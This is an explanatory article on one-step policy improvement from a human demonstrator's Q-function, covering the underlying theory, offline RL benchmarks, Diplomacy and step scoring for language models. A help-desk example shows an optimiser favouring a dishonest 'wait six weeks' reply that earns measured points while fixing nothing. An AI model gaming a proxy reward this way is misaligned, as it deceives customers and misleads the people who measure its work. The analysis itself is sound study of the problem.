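# One-step policy improvement with a human demonstrator's Q-function: long-run consequences and incentives

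## Demonstrators, rewards and value functions

One-step policy improvement is a method for training an AI system from a record of human behavior. The system first learns to imitate a person, the demonstrator. It then changes its policy once, moving in each situation toward the actions that would turn out best if the demonstrator made every decision after that. The demonstrator's Q-function ranks the possible actions by adding up the rewards from the present to the end of the task, so an action can rank highest because of something that happens a thousand moves later. "One-step" refers to the single change to the policy, not to how far ahead rewards are counted. How much the future affects the system's choices depends on how the Q-function is defined.

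### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its behavior. It describes a task as a series of steps. At each step, someone or something picks an action based on the current state, which includes everything about the situation that matters for what comes next. The world then moves to a new state and gives a reward, which is a single number. A policy, usually written π, gives the probability of each action in every state, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The demonstrator also has a policy, even if she couldn't write it down. It is called the behavior policy, β, and β(a|s) is how often she takes action a in state s.

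Suppose a customer reports a slow laptop to a worker at a company's computer help desk. The worker can restart it remotely and close the ticket, or keep the ticket open and run a full diagnosis. She restarts it 80% of the time and runs the diagnosis 20%, and those percentages are her behavior policy for that state. As rewards, the company gives her 2 points for closing a ticket on the day it comes in and 5 points for a fault that nobody reports again within a month.

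The return is the total reward from some step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

The return is the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ squared times the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its value, so the return depends on rewards far in the future. For tasks that end, γ can be 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards.

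### Three value functions

How good a situation is depends on who acts from then on. A beginner may lose from a chess position that a grandmaster would win. Every value function is therefore defined for a particular policy, and the three that matter here are defined for the demonstrator's policy.

V^β(s) = E[ G | start in s; β picks every action ]

This is the value of state s, which is the expected return from s if the demonstrator makes the present decision and all later ones. The E stands for an average over all randomness, including the randomness in her own choices.

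Q^β(s,a) = E[ G | start in s; take a now; β picks every later action ]

This is the behavior Q-function, the expected return if someone takes action a now, whether or not the demonstrator would have chosen it, and she chooses every action after that. The condition after the last semicolon is the human continuation. The Q-function equals the reward for this action plus the discounted expected value to the demonstrator of the next state s′: Q^β(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V^β(s′)].

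A^β(s,a) = Q^β(s,a) − V^β(s)

The last one is the advantage. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2023) describes it as how much better an action is than the average performance expected from that state. A positive advantage means the action beats what the demonstrator does on average.

In the help desk example with γ = 0.9, a restart closes the ticket and earns 2 points immediately. The fault stays away in only one case out of five, so the 5 points for a lasting repair, which come one step later, are worth 1 on average. That gives Q^β(restart) = 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. A diagnosis earns nothing immediately, but the worker then uses it to replace the faulty part and fix the fault for good, so Q^β(diagnose) = 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Her average value is V^β = 0.8 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 3.22. The advantage is therefore −0.32 for a restart and +1.28 for a diagnosis,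 even though the restart earns more points immediately.

Her advantages, weighted by how often she takes each action, sum to zero because V^β is the average of Q^β over her own choices. So whenever the actions she takes differ in quality, at least one of them is better than her average. A system can improve on her by taking that action more often, without needing any action she doesn't already take.

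But the 4.5 points also depend on what she does next. Suppose she files her diagnoses and never acts on them, so that the fault does not return in one case out of five, as before. Then Q^β(diagnose) falls to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, her average becomes 2.5, and the diagnosis has an advantage of −1.6. The laptop and the action are the same, so the drop comes entirely from what the demonstrator does with the result.

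### Between imitation and full-horizon RL

Pure imitation uses none of these value functions. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, treats the record as a prediction problem: given the state, predict what the demonstrator did. From recorded pairs of states and actions, the training procedure looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ),

that is, the policy under which the recorded actions are as probable as possible. There is no r anywhere in the formula. A perfect clone of the help-desk worker restarts 80% of slow laptops, and it makes no difference to the training whether restarting is a good idea.

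Real clones make mistakes, and the lack of a reward then becomes a problem. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) point out that most imitation methods neither need nor benefit from information about how bad each action is. In their example of a car near a cliff, a method that counts every disagreement with the expert driver as equally bad may learn to drive straight off, because once the car is over the edge the expert "simply chooses" to go straight on and is very easy to imitate. They argue that even a crude estimate of how much harm each error does later may help the learned policy at the task its user cares about.

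Full-horizon RL lies at the other end. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return when that same policy picks all the actions:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … | π picks every action ]

A full-horizon learner need not resemble any human, and each of its actions gets credit for all later reward, including reward that depends on its own later actions. In the example of the worker who never acts on her diagnoses, such a learner can find out that a diagnosis followed by a new part is worth 4.5, against 2.9 for a restart, and it will learn to do both steps. Q^β gives the diagnosis only 0.9, because it is calculated with the worker choosing the second step. A one-step update would favor replacing the part once a diagnosis exists, but it also steers the system away from making the diagnosis.

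One-step improvement combines the reward and long horizon of RL with the starting policy of imitation learning and its assumption that the demonstrator will take the later actions. It estimates Q^β and moves the policy once toward actions with higher Q^β, without re-estimating action values for the new policy.

### Where the reward comes from

Demonstrations are enough for imitation, but estimating Q^β also requires someone to supply rewards, because Q^β is a sum of rewards.

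Sometimes the reward is an outcome already in the record, such as a profit, a patient's recovery or a fault that does not recur. In other tasks a programmer defines the reward, such as points in a computer game or minus one for each time step a robot remains in a maze. People can also rate the behavior, and then it matters a great deal whether they do so before or after seeing the results.

The remaining option is to infer the reward from the demonstrator's behavior by looking for a reward under which her choices make sense. Many rewards fit any given behavior (a reward of zero everywhere fits all behavior, because it makes every action equally good), so the method needs an assumption about how well she pursues her goals. Under the simplest assumption, that she pursues them perfectly, her policy is already optimal for the inferred reward, so no action has a positive advantage and one-step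 improvement cannot improve on it. For the inferred reward to be useful, the method's designers must assume that she makes mistakes and have some idea of what those mistakes look like.

The calculation uses the measured reward, whatever its origin. The intended reward is the score the designers would give if they saw and understood everything. At the help desk, the company wants laptops that work, but it measures whether anybody reports the fault again within a month. Suppose the worker has a third action available, which is to tell the customer that the machine needs about six weeks to settle down and then close the ticket. The laptop stays slow, but the action earns 2 points today and, because the customer waits, 5 more at the next step. Its measured Q^β is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, which is well above that of the diagnosis.

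An imitator gives this answer as often as the worker does, which may be almost never. A one-step improver that uses the company's points as its reward will give it more often. The imitator learns only from the worker's actions, so her honesty limits it directly. The improver also relies on the points, so it inherits any fault in them. Adding Q^β to imitation has this drawback even if every estimate is exact.

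### Where the idea comes from

The method's two steps, evaluating a policy and then improving it, date back at least to *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, where Howard (1960) called them the value-determination operation and the policy-improvement routine. He combined them in a cycle he named policy iteration, which computes the values of the current policy, switches to the actions that score best by those values, and repeats until nothing changes. One-step improvement runs this cycle once, starting from a human's policy.

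The book used artificial examples, such as a toymaker, but the actual motive was commercial and secret at the time. In a recollection first published in 1978, Howard (2002) describes a study of how the retailer Sears, Roebuck should mail its catalogs. The model had about 50 states, with one transition each season, and the reward was the marginal profit minus the cost of the catalogs. The best mailing policy differed from the one in use. It also differed from the policy with the highest expected immediate return, because it accounted for how a mailing changed later states. The predicted gain was a few percent, or several million dollars a year, and results from the full set of customers later came close to that. Howard had found the best policy with value iteration, which was slow on the vacuum-tube computers of the day. The experience made him suspect there was a more direct method, and he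 developed policy iteration after about six months of work. Richard Bellman had published on iteration in policy space in 1957, but Howard writes that he did not know of it, though his adviser may have.

Howard's cycle has no demonstrator. Ross and Bagnell added one in their algorithm AggreVaTe. They work with costs, so lower is better, and their "cost-to-go" is the expert's Q-function with the sign reversed. In each practice run, the learner performs the task up to a random moment and tries an action, and then the expert takes over and finishes. The total cost from that action onward is one sample of the expert's cost-to-go. The learner trains on these samples to choose actions with a low cost-to-go before the next round of runs. Unlike one-step improvement, AggreVaTe therefore updates its policy many times. The rounds change which states the samples come from, but the expert still completes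 the task in every round. Ross and Bagnell note that an earlier algorithm, SEARN, calls for the cost-to-go of the learner's current policy, but that its users generally substituted the expert's.

The "one-step" label comes from offline RL, which learns from a fixed set of records without acting in the world. Most deep-learning methods in that field evaluated and improved the policy over many rounds. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) used only one round and beat the earlier results of many-round methods on a large part of a standard benchmark. As the title suggests, they attribute this to avoiding off-policy evaluation. From the second round on, a method has to estimate the value of a policy that did not produce the records, and those estimates go wrong easily. Q^β avoids the problem because the records show what happened when β itself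 carried on. They cite several predecessors from 2019 to 2021, one of which used the name "behavior value estimation". In their paper β is whatever policy collected the data, even a random one, so a human demonstrator is only one of the cases the method covers.

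## How one improvement step is computed and how much it gains

Most of the training in a one-step method goes into estimating Q^β. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained their copy of β for 500,000 steps, their estimate of Q^β for 2 million, and then the improved policy for 100,000.

### Estimating Q^β from the records

Fitting β is ordinary behavior cloning, so the new part is the score, Q^β(s,a). The simplest way to estimate it, called Monte Carlo estimation, is to find every moment in the records where the demonstrator took action a in state s, add up the discounted rewards that followed, and average the sums. This assumes only that the records come from β, but a sum of a thousand rewards includes the randomness of a thousand steps, so it takes many records to get an accurate average. In most tasks the same state also never occurs twice, so a neural network has to learn to predict the returns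 and generalize between similar states.

The usual alternative works on short fragments of the record. Each fragment holds a state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′, and the initials give the method its name, SARSA. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small on average:

( Q(s,a) − [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) ] )²

The network's estimate for the next step replaces the rest of the record, which removes most of the effect of luck. Because a′ is the action the demonstrator took, the estimates converge to the value of her policy. Q-learning, a standard method for full-horizon RL, uses nearly the same formula but replaces Q(s′,a′) with the highest Q-value of any action in s′.

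That small difference determines whether the Q-function assumes that the human will choose the later actions. Suppose the help-desk worker acts on half of her diagnoses and files the rest. Averaged over her records, the SARSA target for a diagnosis is 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.7 points, just below the 2.9 for a restart. Q-learning assumes the best next action every time, so its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points.

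*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) compared these options on nine Atari games, using fixed recordings of play. Learning from Monte Carlo returns did poorly. The SARSA-style estimate, followed by a single improvement step when the system started to play, did about as well as a refined version of Q-learning that improves its policy throughout training.

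### Greedy and soft updates

The greedy update takes the action with the highest score in each state:

π(s) = argmax over a of Q^β(s,a)

The soft update keeps all of the demonstrator's actions and shifts probability toward the better ones:

π(a|s) = β(a|s) · exp( A^β(s,a) / λ ) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all possible policies, this one maximizes the expected Q^β minus λ times the KL divergence from β, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. So λ sets the penalty for departing from the demonstrator. When λ is very large, the system imitates her closely, and as λ falls toward zero, it approaches the greedy choice among the actions she sometimes takes. An action she never takes keeps probability zero at any λ.

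Take the worker who does follow up her diagnoses, and suppose that once in a thousand tickets she tells the customer to wait six weeks, the answer that earns 6.5 points and repairs nothing. The soft update then gives these probabilities:

| λ | Restart (2.9 points) | Diagnose (4.5 points) | "Wait six weeks" (6.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 77.3% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
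| 1 | 43.9% | 54.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 69.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.04% | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Between λ = 10 and λ = 0.5, the update mostly does what the company hoped for. At λ = 0.25, the policy mostly gives the useless answer. With a lower λ, the same gap in points changes behavior more, regardless of what earns the points.

When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, Z(s) can't be computed by listing every action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried three versions that avoid this. One draws M actions from the copy of β, with M between 2 and 100, and takes the best-scoring one. Another trains a policy to maximize Q^β minus the KL penalty. The third repeats behavior cloning but weights each recorded action by exp(A^β/λ), so that the system copies the demonstrator's better actions more closely than her worse ones. In the first version,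 M replaces λ in controlling how far the policy can move from β. For example, an action she takes once in a thousand times appears among ten draws only about 1% of the time.

### Why errors matter once a maximum is taken

In practice the scores are estimates, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 3 points, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 4.5 on average, so the action the system picks will seem to have an advantage of about 1.5 points when it is no better than the others. With a hundred actions, the apparent advantage is about 2.5 points.

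The errors are worst where there are the fewest records. If the demonstrator never took an action in a certain kind of state, the network has to extrapolate its value, and Gulcehre and colleagues point out that the result can be arbitrarily high. In Q-learning, the inflated value becomes part of the training target for the previous state, which inflates that state's value too. A system that acts in the world would correct the error by trying the overrated action and getting a lower reward than predicted, but a system that learns from a fixed record can't. Gulcehre and colleagues construct a small example in which the values grow without limit.

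SARSA avoids this loop because its formula uses only recorded actions. The final greedy choice lacks this protection because it compares all actions, recorded or not. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore added a ranking term to the training, which lowers the score of any action that comes too close to the recorded action's score, and does so more strongly in episodes that went well. With this term, their one-step method beat every earlier method they compared on the Atari benchmark. But most of that gain came from the ranking term, which also helped Q-learning. Without it, the one-step method had an advantage mainly when they used only a small fraction of the recordings and Q-learning's overestimates became enormous.

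### The policy improvement theorem

With exact scores, a single update cannot make things worse. Suppose a new policy π does at least as well as the demonstrator's average in every state, judged by her own Q-function:

Σ π(a|s) Q^β(s,a) ≥ V^β(s) for every state s, where the sum runs over the actions a.

The policy improvement theorem then guarantees that V^π(s) ≥ V^β(s) for every s. The greedy update meets the condition because a maximum is never below an average, and the soft update meets it because it moves probability from lower-scoring actions to higher-scoring ones.

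The proof hands decisions from β to π one at a time. If π makes the first decision and the demonstrator makes the rest, the condition guarantees that the value does not fall:

V^β(s₀) ≤ E_π[ r₀ + γ V^β(s₁) ]

The term V^β(s₁) is the value of letting her take over one step later. Let π make that decision too, and the same condition applies again:

V^β(s₀) ≤ E_π[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² V^β(s₂) ] ≤ … ≤ E_π[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ] = V^π(s₀)

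One update can raise the return over the whole future because it changes the policy in every state, and the system follows the updated policy at every step of the task. At each step, it takes an action whose score includes its long-run consequences.

### How large the gain is

The theorem gives only the direction. The performance difference lemma, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues take from a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford, gives the size:

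J(π) − J(β) = E_π[ A^β(s₀,a₀) + γ A^β(s₁,a₁) + γ² A^β(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The gain is the discounted sum of the demonstrator's advantages along the new policy's path. Each advantage equals r + γV^β(s′) − V^β(s) on average, so all the V^β terms in the sum cancel except the one for the starting state. If the new policy's actions have an average advantage of 0.1 points and the task lasts a hundred steps without discounting, the gain is 10 points.

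The lemma is exact, but it averages over the states that π visits, and the records contain the states that β visits. A system that has changed its behavior may drift into situations the demonstrator rarely saw, where nobody has checked that its choices have a positive advantage. A related result gives a guarantee in terms of the recorded states. Write g(s) for the average advantage of π's choices in state s, M for the largest absolute value of g in any state, and D(s) for the share of probability that π has moved away from β's choices. Then

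J(π) − J(β) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · E[ g(s) − 2γ/(1−γ) · M · D(s) ], averaged over β's states.

The subtracted term penalizes drift, and the penalty is large: at γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1−γ) is 198. Even if g were the same in every state, the bound would guarantee a gain only if the update moved less than about half a percent of the probability. Useful updates move far more than that. Brandfonbrener and colleagues replace the large factor with an adjustable penalty and present the theory as motivation for the method. The theory supports little more than that, so experiments are needed to show how well one step does in practice.

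### When one step is already optimal

Stopping after one round of policy iteration normally leaves something behind. In some tasks it leaves nothing. Gulcehre and colleagues prove this for tasks that satisfy the following conditions:

- each action leads to one definite next state;
- every attempt ends after finitely many steps, and there is no discounting;
- the only reward comes at the end and has just two possible values, success or failure;
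- from every state where success is still possible, β has some chance of reaching it, however small.

If Q^β is exact, its greedy policy then succeeds from every state where β has some chance of success, even if the demonstrator performs terribly on average. An action scores above the value of failure only if β can succeed after taking it. The greedy policy always picks such an action, so success remains possible at each step until the attempt ends.

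One step can still come close to the optimum outside these conditions. In a small grid world, Gulcehre and colleagues started from a policy that moves at random and has a value of −9.518 from the starting square. One exact greedy step raised the value to 42.160, compared with an optimum of 42.359.

These examples are small and chosen to make a point, but *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) covers 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 come from Procgen (a set of generated video games), and 33 are grid worlds. Their horizons range from 10 to 200 steps. For each task, a program listed every state, sometimes tens of millions of them, and computed the exact Q-function of a policy that picks actions at random. Acting greedily on this Q-function was optimal in 104 of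 the 155 tasks. This included 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO, a popular full-horizon RL algorithm, solved within 5 million steps, and 24 of the other 60.

So in about two-thirds of these tasks, a single improvement on random button-pressing gives perfect play. Laidlaw and colleagues use this observation to define a task's effective horizon. It measures roughly how many steps ahead a planner must search exhaustively before it can judge the resulting positions by random play, and it also accounts for how many random continuations the planner needs to judge them reliably. Their test algorithm tries each action or short sequence of actions, plays on at random several times, and keeps the action with the best average result. In more than half of the tasks, it found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN, a deep form of Q-learning.

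Results from deterministic games might overstate how well the method works. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, a follow-up from 2023, adds "sticky actions", which make the outcome of a button press uncertain. More than half of its tasks can still be approximately solved by one greedy step from random play, and many more can be if a few rounds of value iteration come before the greedy step.

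Exact Q-values for a random player are an idealized case, though. A human demonstrator has habits and doesn't try everything as a random player does, and Q-values can be computed exactly only where a program can list every state.

### Results from fixed records

With estimated scores, more rounds of improvement can do harm. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that learn to run or hop, using datasets from the D4RL benchmark. "Medium" data come from a half-trained controller, "medium-expert" data mix in records from a fully trained one, and "random" data come from random movements. A score of 100 corresponds roughly to expert performance. The last three columns all use the same code and the same KL penalty, and differ only in how often the method re-estimates values and updates the policy:

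| Robot and data | Behavior cloning | One step | Five steps | Continual alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 60.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 93.6 | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 48.1 | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
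| HalfCheetah, random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d, random | 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Each figure is an average over ten training runs. One improvement step beats cloning in every case, often by a wide margin, and on medium data it clearly beats methods that take more steps. On random data, more steps help two of the three robots, though all the scores are poor. However, the team chose the strength of the penalty by trying six values in the simulator, which someone with only recorded data could not do.

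One explanation treats errors in the estimates as extra rewards. A policy trained on wrong values gets better at collecting the errors as well as the real rewards, and each further round moves it further into regions where the data are sparse and the errors are large. Q^β contains only the errors along the demonstrator's own paths, where the data are densest.

In a grid world of 15 by 15 squares, the recorded behavior determined whether one update did better than several. One corner gives a reward of 1, and the squares along two walls give noisy rewards that average −0.5. When the recorded behavior was 20% optimal and 80% random, the first update gave the best policy, and later rounds steered it toward squares whose recorded rewards were high by chance. When the optimal 20% was replaced with moves in the worst direction, several rounds did much better than one. The data then included many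 visits to the noisy squares, so their estimated values were accurate, but few visits to the good corner, so Q^β carried little information about it to the rest of the grid.

The demonstrator's quality also affects how much one step gains over cloning. On a navigation task in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, Gulcehre and colleagues found that cloning an expert beat every offline RL method they tried, including their own one-step method. The expert rarely deviated from its route, so the records gave little basis for comparing actions. When they replaced a quarter of the expert's actions with random ones, cloning got worse and the one-step method overtook it.

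### When several rounds do better

One step does worst when success requires a chain of actions that the demonstrator seldom completes. For example, she might have to choose the right door at ten points along a corridor, where she chooses correctly 10% of the time at each point, a wrong choice ends the attempt, and only reaching the end earns a reward of 1. A wrong door is always worth 0, while the right door is worth 1 at the last point but only 0.1⁹, or one billionth, at the first, because she still has to make the other nine choices correctly. The exact Q^β still ranks the right door first, as the theorem of Gulcehre and colleagues requires, but a difference that small can't be detected from any realistic set of records. If some of the records start at later doors, a method that re-estimates values after each update can learn the last choice, value the right door before it at nearly 1,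 and work backward to the start.

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this by comparing k soft updates with one, assuming that the records sufficiently cover the states an optimal policy would visit. If the behavior in the records is poor enough, the advantage of k updates grows with the length of the task. The typical case is "stitching", in which a good solution combines pieces of several failed attempts.

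Their experiments are consistent with this. In grid worlds with noisy data, several improvement steps beat one. On seven Atari games, with records that mixed play by an expert agent and by less-trained versions of it, the one-step method did significantly worse than Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a full-horizon method designed to lower its estimates for unfamiliar actions. The one-step method did worse even though they tuned its settings by running it in the games.

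That seems to contradict Gulcehre and colleagues, whose one-step method beat CQL on Atari. But their method included their ranking term, and they ran CQL with its published settings, while Kumar and colleagues used different data and tuned CQL carefully. Because CQL differs from a one-step method in more than the number of rounds, the grid-world result is cleaner evidence on whether extra rounds help, though it concerns much simpler tasks.

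### Several updates under the same scores

A method can also update its policy several times without re-estimating what actions are worth. With the exact soft update, this is equivalent to updating once with a smaller λ. For example, applying the update twice with the same advantages gives β · exp(2A^β/λ), up to the normalizing constant, which is the same as applying it once with half the λ.

Other ways of limiting the change behave differently. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) studies chains of policies in which each policy stays close to the previous one and all follow the same critic, the network that estimates action values. The paper proves that two short steps can reach policies that a single step of any length cannot, when the penalty is the squared distance between actions.

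They tested this on nine D4RL tasks with four training runs each. A setting T fixes the total length of the steps, and a larger T ties the policy less closely to the recorded actions. With T up to 1.5, a single step scored 66.6 on average and a chain of four scored 69.1. With T above 1.5 and up to 10, the single step fell to 41.9, while the chain averaged 79.9. Above 10, both did badly, averaging 19.3 and 41.4. The chain is therefore less sensitive to T, which is hard to choose in advance, although the team chose the boundaries between these ranges after seeing the results.

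The reason for the gain is less clear. In these runs the critic learned from the actions of the first policy in the chain, so its scores were not Q^β. That first policy also took a smaller step than a lone policy would, which changed the critic. When Choi and colleagues tied the later policies to the first one instead of to their predecessors, the average result was slightly better, by 0.73 points. With a critic that does not depend on the policy, longer chains helped on some tasks and collapsed on others. The study supports taking small steps under a given critic, but it does not show whether a second evaluation of the new policy would help.

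### One-turn search over human play

The demonstrators so far have been programs, but the board game Diplomacy offers a test with human ones. Seven players compete to control a map of Europe, they all move at the same time, and hardly anyone wins without cooperating. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built a program for the version in which players cannot talk. They first trained an imitation policy on 46,148 online games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings.

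On each turn, the program lists every player's most likely moves under the imitation policy. It tries combinations of these moves, assuming that all seven players follow the imitation policy afterward. To save time, it simulates only two or three rounds of movement, and then a network trained on human games estimates the final score. The value of a move is therefore its long-run value under human continuation, as in Q^β. Because the other players are choosing too, the program computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn, in which each player's choices respond to everyone else's. It then plays its own part of that equilibrium instead of simply taking the move with the highest value.

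In 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website, the program scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 14.3% (one-seventh of the total) for the average human player. It ranked 17th among 901 players. In a separate test against six copies of an older imitation program, the new imitation policy scored 20.2% by itself. Adding the search raised this score a lot, even when the program considered only two sampled moves. Simulating more than three or four rounds of movement brought no further gain.

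Gray and colleagues' program went from better-than-average imitation to the top 2% of players by improving one turn at a time. The result also depends on how well the human model predicts both the opponents' moves and the program's own later moves. The program did best against copies of its own imitation policy, whose behavior it could predict most accurately.

A softer version of the step keeps the program closer to human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a search that penalizes KL divergence from a human imitation policy, the same kind of penalty that λ sets in the soft update. The program predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played much more strongly. At a moderate λ, a system can apparently gain considerable skill while still making recognizably human choices.

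### Step scores for language models

The same calculation works for a language model solving a math problem. The state is the problem plus the text so far, an action is the next step of reasoning, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A fixed model replaces the demonstrator. With no discounting, Q^β(s,a) is the probability that this model reaches the correct answer when it continues from state s after step a.

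*Math-Shepherd* (2024) used this idea to grade reasoning steps without human graders. From each step, a model writes several completions, and the share that end in the known correct answer can serve as the step's score. A second model learns to predict such scores, so a system can score steps without generating completions every time.

Suppose four out of eight completions succeed from the text so far. Six out of eight succeed after one candidate for the next step, and only three after another. The estimated advantages are +0.25 and −0.125, so a one-step update shifts probability toward the first candidate. The success rate after each candidate is a Monte Carlo estimate of Q^β. A computer can generate more continuations whenever they are needed, but a human's records are limited to what she happened to do.

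Written math also fits the conditions under which one improvement step is optimal. Adding a step to a text has only one possible result, a length limit keeps every attempt finite, and the only reward is for whether the final answer is correct. If the fixed model has any chance of solving a problem, exact scores for all possible next steps would be enough to solve it every time. But the scores have to be estimated, and if the model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, eight completions from each candidate step will almost certainly all fail, so every score will be zero.

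Noise is also a problem at moderate difficulty. If every candidate has a true success rate of 50%, a score based on eight completions has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. The highest-scoring of sixteen such candidates will have a score of around 80%, but choosing it gains nothing. More completions reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many.

Even a perfect estimate measures how well the fixed model does after a step, not whether the step is correct. A flawed step gets a high score if the model tends to correct the flaw later, or if it often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. A sound but unusual step gets a low score if the model can't continue from it successfully.

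## Is the update short-sighted?

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard reinforcement learning textbook, calls an agent with a discount factor of zero "myopic" because it tries to maximize only its immediate reward. AI safety researchers adopted the term because a system that ignores the future has nothing to gain from long-term schemes. *Open Problems with Myopia*, for example, presents some kinds of myopic agents as a possible way to build safe advanced AI.

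One-step improvement can look short-sighted because it changes the policy once, and the updated system then only has to compare the scores of the currently available actions. Whether it is short-sighted depends on what the scores include and on what "myopic" means, since people use the word in at least four ways.

### Eating the seed or planting it

Suppose the demonstrator is a farmer with a bag of seed grain. Eating the grain gives 2 points now. Planting it gives nothing now and 10 points much later, at the harvest, but only if she tends the crop in between. She does that with probability p, and there is no discounting. Then

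Q^β(eat) = 2

Q^β(plant) = 0 + 10p

If she tends her crops 60% of the time, planting scores 6 and the greedy update plants. If she tends them only 10% of the time, planting scores 1 and the update eats the seed. The switch comes at p = 0.2. Here is how the update compares with a rule that looks only at the immediate reward, and with an agent that plans to carry out every step itself:

| Rule | She tends 60% of the time | She tends 10% of the time |
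|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate reward | Eat (2 against 0) | Eat (2 against 0) |
| Highest Q^β | Plant (6 against 2) | Eat (2 against 1) |
| Best plan under full-horizon RL | Plant (10 against 2) | Plant (10 against 2) |

With a diligent farmer, the update gives up two certain points for a harvest months away, which a rule based on immediate reward would never do. But if the farmer is careless, the update misses the best available plan, planting the seed and tending it, which earns 10 points.

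The long wait for the harvest does not affect the second result. If the crop ripened overnight, planting would still score 1 with the careless farmer, and the update would still eat the seed. If the harvest were worth 30 points instead of 10, planting would score 3 and the update would plant, however long the crop took.

The delay before a reward affects the update only through the discount factor. Suppose the harvest comes a hundred steps after planting and the farmer tends the crop 60% of the time. At γ = 0.99, planting scores about 2.2, slightly more than eating the seed. At γ = 0.98, planting scores about 0.8, and the updated policy is to eat the seed.

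The update also changes what the system does after planting. Once a seed is in the ground, tending it is worth 10 points and neglecting it is worth nothing, so the updated policy always tends, even if the farmer tends only one crop in ten. But with a farmer this careless, the system eats the seed instead of planting it, because its score for planting is based on how often she tends her crops, not on how often it would. The same problem arises with the help-desk worker who files her diagnoses and never acts on them.

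This is consistent with the theorem of Gulcehre and colleagues that a single exact step is optimal whenever the demonstrator has some chance of success. Their theorem covers only tasks with two possible results, success and failure. The grain task has three, because eating the seed earns a modest, certain reward. If eating were worth nothing, planting would be the better choice at any p above zero, and the update would find the best plan even starting from the careless farmer.

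### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument that the update is not short-sighted goes as follows:

1. A short-sighted rule makes the same choice whatever happens later, as long as the present situation and the immediate rewards stay the same.
2. Q^β(s,a) changes when the later consequences of action a change.
3. The update's choices follow Q^β.
4. Therefore the update's choices can change when only later consequences change, and the update is not short-sighted.

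Under Premise 1, we test whether a rule is short-sighted by keeping the present fixed, changing the future, and seeing whether the rule's choice changes. A rule with a discount factor of zero chooses to eat the seed whether the harvest is worth 10 points or 10 million. The update, by contrast, switches from eating to planting when the careless farmer's harvest rises from 10 points to 30. But Premise 1 is a definition, so anyone who uses "short-sighted" in another sense can reject it without being wrong.

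Premise 2 follows from the formula Q^β(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V^β(s′)], whose second term accounts for later rewards. That term disappears if the discount factor is zero. Later effects also leave Q^β unchanged if they aren't scored, if they happen after the task ends, or if they could happen only if someone did what the farmer never does. For example, if planting exhausts the soil but the reward doesn't measure soil quality, planting keeps its 6 points. The update therefore responds to only some later consequences, but a rule that responds to even one fails the test in premise 1.

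Premise 3 needs care because a change in Q^β doesn't always change the choice. If the diligent farmer's harvest rises from 10 points to 12, planting scores 7.2 instead of 6. The greedy update still chooses planting, while the soft update gives it somewhat more probability. A later event that is equally likely after every action affects neither update. If the farmer will inherit 5 points next year whatever she does, both scores rise by 5 and their difference stays the same. The conclusion is therefore only that the choice "can change", and one example is enough to show that.

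All of this applies to the exact Q^β. A network that has not learned that planting leads to harvests may give planting a score close to zero, and the resulting policy would eat the seed every time and look short-sighted. More records of planted fields could correct this estimation error, but they would not change a rule with a discount factor of zero, which gives later harvests no weight.

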